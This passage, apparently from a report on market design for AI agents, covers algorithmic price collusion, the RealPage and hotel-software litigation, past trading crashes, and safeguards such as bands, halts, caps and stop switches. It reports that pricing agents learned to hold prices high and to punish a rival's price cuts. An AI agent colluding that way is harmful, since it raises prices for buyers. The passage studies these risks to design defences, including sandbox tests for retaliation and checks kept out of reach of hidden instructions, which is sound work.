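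A marketplace can also make collusion harder by showing sellers less price information. Tran and Yu's agents matched price cuts by copying their rival's last price. If sellers see only each batch's clearing price, they have a harder time spotting who undercut a collusive price. Buyers still need to see prices to compare offers, though, and a seller's agent can often pose as a buyer to see them too.

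### When the price setter is the means of collusion

Competitors can also collude through a shared price setter. RealPage, the largest US provider of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, recommends rents to landlords who compete with one another. In a case filed in August 2024, the Justice Department alleged that the software used landlords' private data, such as new leases and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to their competitors, and that built-in limits tended to push rents up (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV.

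RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it can use only the landlord's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage can train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
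- It can't hinder landlords from rejecting a recommendation.
- Limits on rent rises and falls must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The rule on symmetry matters because if software lets a price rise by 5% in one step but fall by only 2%, a full rise followed by a full fall leaves the price 2.9% higher, even if demand is back where it started.

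A court in Tennessee approved the settlements of renters' class actions (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states argue that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Washington, DC, also has a case pending.

### What the law prohibits

US courts have not banned shared pricing software outright. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used software from the same company. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that the two rulings are largely compatible because the allegations differed.

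In the Atlantic City case, the plaintiffs say that the software combined the hotels' private price and occupancy data to recommend rates to all of them. The hotels allegedly accepted about 90% of the recommendations, and the software scored them on how often they overrode it. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that such cases can proceed if competitors' private data were pooled, and otherwise fail. The Third Circuit decided only that the Atlantic City case could proceed, so the plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

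Some states and cities have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to limit competition, and has tried to make such cases easier to bring, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. Connecticut has banned certain rent-setting software. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025) lists eight cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Seattle, that acted against rent-setting algorithms between October 2024 and July 2025.

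An arbiter that runs a batch auction also collects competitors' private offers and produces one price, but the sellers still compete, because each chooses its own ask and a lower ask is more likely to sell. A platform that recommends a price and lets sellers adjust it, like the vehicle-rental marketplace, is closer to the RealPage case. So is a company whose agents set prices for many competing sellers and learn from all their private records. Both could reduce the risk by basing each recommendation on public prices and the seller's own data, and by never penalising a seller for ignoring it.

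Competition law is harder to apply to agents that learn to match prices on their own, because it depends on finding an agreement. The two agents of Tran and Yu's that charged $2 and responded to every price cut exchanged no private data and used no common adviser. A marketplace can act without waiting for the law to change, since it decides which agents to admit. It could run each pricing agent against a copy of itself in a sandbox, force a price cut, and refuse entry to agents that retaliate.

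## Preventing crashes: lessons from high-frequency trading failures

A market can also fail when nobody is cheating. In some of the worst failures of automated trading, programs followed their instructions exactly and lost billions of dollars in minutes.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade that day. Their findings and the official report by the two US regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, give this sequence:

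1. Worries about European government debt had made traders cautious. Open buy orders for E-minis fell from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon.
2. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
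3. Fast traders built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their risk.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, fast traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, many of them to each other, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Open buy orders shrank to $58 million.
5. At 2:45:28, with the price down 5.1% in 13 minutes, CME's software stopped trading for five seconds. The price then steadied, and it was back near its earlier level by 3:08.

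The 9% target made the program sell more when trading volume rose. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the company had previously made a similarly large sale over five hours, partly by hand.

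Fast traders did not start the crash, and they could not have absorbed it. In a version published later in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms traded in much the same way as on the three days before. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the sell program. (A London trader later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same contract, though how much that contributed is disputed.)

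During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then reopened with its usual start-of-day auction, so the recovery began with something much like a batch auction. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. CME has an interest in defending its own software, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses followed by an auction. This is only one case, so nobody can be sure that the price would have kept falling without the pause.

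The pause covered only the futures, and individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had shut themselves down, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a cent and some at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but sales at half the 2:40 price stood.

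Batch auctions would probably have slowed the selling. A trader that buys and sells 1,000 contracts in the same auction does both at the same price, so it gains nothing. Much of the volume that sped up the sell program would therefore have disappeared.

The shortage of buyers would have remained. During the fall, the large traders that Kirilenko and colleagues call fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, and the price had to drop until other traders were willing to buy the rest. A longer wait between auctions gives those traders more time to arrive, which fits Jagannathan's finding that auctions a minute apart softened crashes while auctions a second apart did not.

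An arbiter with its own estimate of the index could have kept the price where it was. Fewer traders would have bought at that price, so the arbiter would have had to buy at least $1.9 billion of contracts itself or turn sellers away.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update that missed one computer.

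Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused an old software switch. On seven servers the switch turned on a new feature, but on the eighth it turned on a function Knight had abandoned in 2003. That function had originally stopped once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the function.

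So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders without counting how many shares had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

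A batch auction would not have fixed the fault, and the server would have kept sending orders to every auction. But the arbiter holds all the offers briefly before any of them trade, whereas an order book matches each order on arrival. The arbiter could therefore have detected that one broker accounted for most of the volume in dozens of stocks and postponed those auctions.

A central price would have helped other investors more than Knight. If the arbiter calculated the price from the offers, it would have counted Knight's orders as real demand. If it used its own estimate of each share's value, prices would have stayed sensible, but Knight could still have bought billions of dollars' worth of shares.

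### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and crypto prices plunged. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that day, and the token ATOM briefly traded at $0.001 on Binance, down from $4, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions.

Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 as collateral and buys $10,000 worth. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange liquidates (sells) the position earlier, perhaps after a 9% fall. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral.

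An insurance fund normally covers the $200. When the fund runs out, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which closes the positions of profitable traders and takes some of their profits to fill the gap. Nearly every large exchange ranks these traders by profit multiplied by leverage (position size divided by collateral) and closes the highest scores first. For example, a trader with a $6,000 profit and a position twice their collateral scores 12,000, so they are closed before a trader with a $1,000 profit and a position ten times their collateral, who scores 10,000. The first trader may have held the position to protect against a fall in the price of tokens they own, and loses that protection in the middle of a crash.

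Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, studied Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a blockchain and closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that winning traders lost $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit than was needed to cover the losses. The paper proves that no rule of this kind can keep the exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly all at once. Taking the same percentage from every winner is the fairest method. In the example, if the gap were $700, the two traders would pay $600 and $100.

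Forced selling can cause more forced selling, because each sale lowers the price. If each dollar of forced selling triggers another λ dollars, an initial sale of *V* dollars leads to *V*/(1 − λ) in total, and the total grows without limit if λ reaches 1. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimates that λ was only 0.1 to 0.2 on Hyperliquid, so $100 million of forced selling would have grown to between $111 million and $125 million. The figure was low partly because the exchange's own backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling without sending it to the order book.

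The damage seems to have come from a large shock hitting a market with few open offers. Garcia Seuma estimated that the cost of trading a given amount on Hyperliquid rose to between 3.2 and 9.1 times its usual level, though this is one author's figure for one exchange. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that researchers can't repeat the measurement on Binance because it no longer publishes detailed liquidation records. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that outsiders also can't fully check Binance's automatic closures of positions.

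Batch auctions would have helped prevent trades at prices like $0.001. A sell order in a nearly empty order book trades at whatever bids are left, while an auction gives buyers time to notice a token on sale for a tiny fraction of its value. But waiting is dangerous when traders have borrowed heavily. If the exchange in the example has to wait a minute for the next auction, the price drop may grow from 9% to 12%, opening the $200 gap. Aldridge points out that no trade price forms between auctions, so the exchange would also have to value everyone's collateral at an old price.

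Hyperliquid's backstop already acted as a kind of central arbiter, because it took over positions under the exchange's own rules. It seems to have damped the chain reaction, but the automatic closures of positions that followed passed part of the cost to traders who had done nothing wrong. A central price also doesn't change how much traders have borrowed. Reverre, writing for the exchange group LSEG, argues that forced liquidations add stress to a market at the wrong time. They would do so under any pricing rule.

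### How a central price setter can overshoot

An arbiter that adjusts prices by trial and error, as Lange proposed, can cause violent price swings by itself. Suppose it announces a price for computing time each round, measures excess demand (the hours buyers want minus the hours sellers offer), and then raises the price by *k* dollars for each hour of excess demand. Suppose also that excess demand falls by *b* hours for each dollar the price rises.

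If the price is *e* dollars too high, excess demand is −*b* × *e*, and the arbiter changes the price by −*k* × *b* × *e*. The error in the next round is

(1 − *kb*) × *e*

If *kb* is 0.8, a fifth of the error remains after each round. If *kb* is 2.4, each round multiplies the error by −1.4, so a price that was too high becomes too low by a larger amount, and the error keeps growing. The price settles only if *kb* is between 0 and 2.

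*b* is higher when agents react alike. Suppose sellers offer 60 hours, 120 agents each want one, and the arbiter moves the price by 2 cents per hour of excess demand. If the agents' limits are spread evenly from $5 to $8, a one-dollar rise makes 40 agents drop out, so *b* is 40 and *kb* is 0.8. If the agents run on the same model and read the same news, their limits might all lie between $6 and $7. Then *b* is 120 and *kb* is 2.4. The right price is $6.50 in both cases, because 60 agents will pay it.

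| Round | Price if limits range from $5 to $8 | Price if limits range from $6 to $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| 1 | $6.48 | $6.64 |
| 2 | $6.50 | $6.30 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.77 |
| 4 | $6.50 | $6.12 |
| 5 | $6.50 | $7.04 |
| 6 | $6.50 | $5.84 |
| 7 | $6.50 | $7.04 |

The starting price was only 10 cents off. By round 5 the price in the second market has reached a level at which nobody buys, and from then on it alternates between that level and one at which everybody buys. If the arbiter waits for the price to settle before allowing any trade, this market never opens. If agents trade in every round, some pay over 90 cents more than others for the same hour.

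The arbiter could lower *k* to two-thirds of a cent per hour, which would bring *kb* back to 0.8 for the similar agents. But if the agents turned out to be varied, *kb* would be only about 0.27, and the price would need 15 rounds to close 99% of a gap, compared with three rounds at 0.8. The right setting depends on how similar the agents are, and that can change overnight if many principals switch to the same new model.

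A batch auction avoids the problem because the arbiter can calculate $6.50 in one step from the limits that agents submit. The swings can return if agents base their bids on the previous auction's price. For example, sellers might all add capacity after a high price, find there is too much, and withdraw it.

### Copies of the same model

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, tested how AI investors behave when a run is possible. The agents held shares in a simulated mutual fund and decided whether to redeem them for cash. A fund with very poor investments fails whatever its investors do, and one with very good investments survives even if they all redeem. For funds in between, each investor does best to stay if the others stay and to redeem if the others redeem.

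Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full run. They coordinated on this outcome, which was bad for all of them, because redeeming always paid a small, certain amount, while staying sometimes paid nothing when the fund's investments went bad. After enough such losses, the programs stopped choosing to stay, much as the trading programs in the collusion studies stopped placing large orders.

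Investors that used a language model never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, although they were identical and had the same instructions, because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each of them its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more similar and they took the same action. The Q-learning programs ignored this information.

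In this simulation of a single, simplified decision, copies of a language model disagreed when the situation was ambiguous and agreed when it was clear. This suggests that agents built on one model may not all do the same thing. Their disagreement probably makes a single outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent, and Hadfield and Koh's argument about market prices requires independent mistakes.

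How much independence matters can be calculated. Suppose each of *n* agents misjudges a value by a typical amount σ (the standard deviation), and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the standard deviation of each agent's pricing error (σ) is $1, the average estimate of 100 independent agents is typically off by about 10 cents. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by about 55 cents, even with a million agents.

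A marketplace could measure in advance how alike its agents are. For example, it could send one piece of news to copies of every agent in a sandbox and count how many change their offers, which would give a rough estimate of *b*. If most agents respond alike, the arbiter should take smaller steps, and principals might be better off using a variety of models.

### Price bands

A price band rejects any order too far from a recent price. With a 5% band around $6.50, an agent could not sell an hour for less than about $6.18. Bands are good at stopping trades at absurd prices. During the Flash Crash, more than 98% of shares changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, so a 10% band would have blocked the trades at one cent a share without affecting most others. CME already had bands at the time, and Duffy (2010) listed them among its safeguards in testimony to the US Senate.

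If a 5% price band is centered on the last trade, ten trades in a row at its lower edge take the price down by 40%. US stock exchanges now center the band on the average price over the previous five minutes, which slows this fall. A band can also be too loose to help, or leave out orders it should cover. Knight's price cap rejected orders more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't cover the 212 orders that had arrived before the opening.

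### Halts

A halt stops trading for everyone, usually after a large fall. The US had market-wide halts in 2010, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Regulators then added five-minute pauses for single shares that moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced these with price bands that trigger a pause if the share's price stays at the edge of its band.

On 24 August 2015, that system made things worse for some investors. Shares opened sharply lower, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers price a fund from the shares it holds, which they couldn't do reliably while some of those shares weren't trading. Some funds then sold for far less than their holdings were worth. There was no market-wide halt, because the index didn't fall by the required 7%.

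In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index triggered both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening; it had lasted four trading days. After the first halt, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the index reached the 7% limit, and their selling brought on the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect.

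The US thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last ends trading for the day. In March 2020 the exchanges halted trading four times at 7%. Each time, trading resumed 15 minutes later and the market did not reach the 13% threshold. That is a better record than China's, but the panic also had other causes and remedies, so it doesn't prove that the halts calmed anyone.

An automatic halt also can't reliably distinguish a technical failure from real news. Buy offers vanish in both cases, but after real news the lower price is correct and a halt only delays it. Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *When Quotes Crumble*, built a simulated market in which they knew when a market maker had withdrawn offers for no good reason. Their detector recognised these episodes much better than simpler rules did, but it relied partly on whether the price recovered afterwards, which an arbiter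 can't know if it has to decide immediately.

For a batch market, a short extension may be enough. If an auction would clear at a price more than, say, 10% away from the last one, the arbiter can publish that price, collect offers for another interval and then clear. CME's five-second pause worked similarly, but the extension has to be long enough for the agents in that market, and five seconds would barely give agents that need four seconds to think time to react.

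### Order rate limits

A rate limit caps how many orders an agent can send per second or minute. It works well against runaway software like Knight's, since no customer order needed thousands of trades. It would have done little on 6 May 2010, when fast traders made roughly 24 trades a second per account in the last seconds before the trading pause. A limit tight enough to prevent that would also have hampered ordinary market making.

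Limits on orders can make a crash worse if they also count cancellations. A market maker that has used up its allowance can't withdraw an outdated offer, so market makers have to post fewer offers to avoid getting stuck. A better rule would limit new orders and always let agents cancel. Kirilenko and colleagues prefer changing how orders match to taxes, limits or fees, because fast firms would pass the cost on to other traders. That argument is weaker for an agent marketplace, where agents would rarely reach a sensible limit.

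### Spending caps and checks before trading

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. A cap that blocked further orders could have cut the $460 million loss to a tiny fraction of that.

A cap also has to count open offers. Suppose an agent has a limit of $100 and posts five bids of $30 each. It has spent nothing yet, but if all five bids succeed it owes $150. Knight's limits for its trading groups did not count outstanding orders either. If an agent can borrow, its cap should cover the possible loss and not just the collateral. Binance's Agent OS has no such limit built in.

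Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders before they reach an exchange and block those that break credit limits or look like errors or duplicates. Knight had such checks, but they came before the router, where the fault was. Nothing compared the 212 orders going into the router with the millions coming out. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but the assessment mostly confirmed that existing checks worked and didn't consider what would happen if the router failed. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

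An agent marketplace should therefore run its checks just before an offer takes effect, in software separate from the agent. This separation also prevents hidden instructions to the agent from affecting the checks.

### A stop switch

A stop switch blocks new orders, withdraws open ones and cuts off the agent's access to money. Knight had no procedure for shutting down its router. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the fault, but nobody treated them as alerts. Once trading began, the monitoring tool showed a large position building up but not the limit on its size, and it fell behind as the volume grew. Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old function on those as well.

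The lesson from high-frequency trading failures is that a switch should automatically stop an agent when it breaks a limit, before anyone diagnoses the problem. A person should have to turn the agent back on. The switch shouldn't automatically sell the agent's holdings, because that would be a forced sale into a falling market.

Stopping many agents at once can empty the market of orders, even though stopping one does almost no harm. On 6 May 2010, trading firms' automatic pauses helped remove the buy orders that sellers needed. If thousands of agents share a default setting, such as a shutdown after a 5% loss, they could all leave at the same moment. Varying the threshold slightly between agents would spread out their departures. Market makers could also have a softer shutdown rule that widens their spreads before withdrawing them from the market.

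### If the arbiter itself fails

If all trading relies on a single arbiter, its failure stops everything. On 8 July 2015, a software problem shut the New York Stock Exchange for more than three and a half hours, but shares listed there continued to trade on other exchanges and investors hardly noticed. On 1 October 2020, hardware failed at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the backup didn't take over, and the exchange closed for the whole day. Three smaller Japanese exchanges ran on the same system and closed too, so traders couldn't use them as a fallback.

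The simplest fallback for an agent marketplace is a second operator with its own hardware and software that accepts the same kind of offers. If there isn't one, the rules could let agents trade at posted prices or bargain directly until the arbiter returns, as long as prices stay within a band around the last good clearing price. The worst choice is to keep trading at that old price without limit, because any agent that knows the price is wrong can profit at others' expense.

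Agents need to know in advance what happens to their offers if an arbiter fails halfway through an auction. The simplest rule is that all unsettled offers expire. An agent can then buy elsewhere without the risk of buying two hours of computing time when it wanted one. Clear rules also keep market makers trading. On 6 May 2010, many firms were reluctant to trade because they couldn't tell which trades the exchanges would cancel.

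### Markets with no central operator

When agents bargain directly with each other or trade with a pool on a blockchain, no operator sees the whole market. Some safeguards still work because a principal or a payment service can apply them to a single agent.

| Safeguard | Who could apply it without a central operator | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | The agent's owner, by setting a worst acceptable price for each trade | A shared reference price |
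| Market-wide halt | Nobody | The whole safeguard |
| Order rate limit | A wallet or payment service | Any limit on an owner with several wallets |
| Spending cap | A wallet or payment service | Little |
| Check before trading | The agent's owner or payment service | A view of what other agents are doing |
| Stop switch | The owner, by withdrawing the agent's right to pay | A way to stop someone else's agent |
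| Fallback | Each agent, by keeping a second way to trade and pay | A common rule for unfinished trades |

The main weakness is the missing halt, even with several operators. In 2010, CME could pause its futures but not the shares that traded elsewhere, and Duffy's testimony called for consistent halt rules across markets. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* makes a similar point about crypto, where each exchange applies its own rules and prices form in many places at once. Chitra notes that Hyperliquid could respond to earlier manipulation with emergency measures because a small group controls parts of the exchange, and thinks such a response would have been nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange.

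Trading without an operator also has an advantage, because there is no single price for everyone to react to. If one seller's agent malfunctions and offers research reports for a cent, that seller loses money on its own reports, but other sellers' prices need not change. This protection is weaker if the agents all consult the same price feed or use the same payment service.

Payments need particular care when no operator can sort out mistakes. If an agent's 32-cent payment appears to have failed, the agent may try again through a second service. If the first payment was only delayed, both can go through, and a program that keeps retrying without counting the payments it has sent would repeat Knight's error on a small scale. The agent should cancel the first payment or wait for it to expire before sending another, and its spending cap should apply to both services combined.
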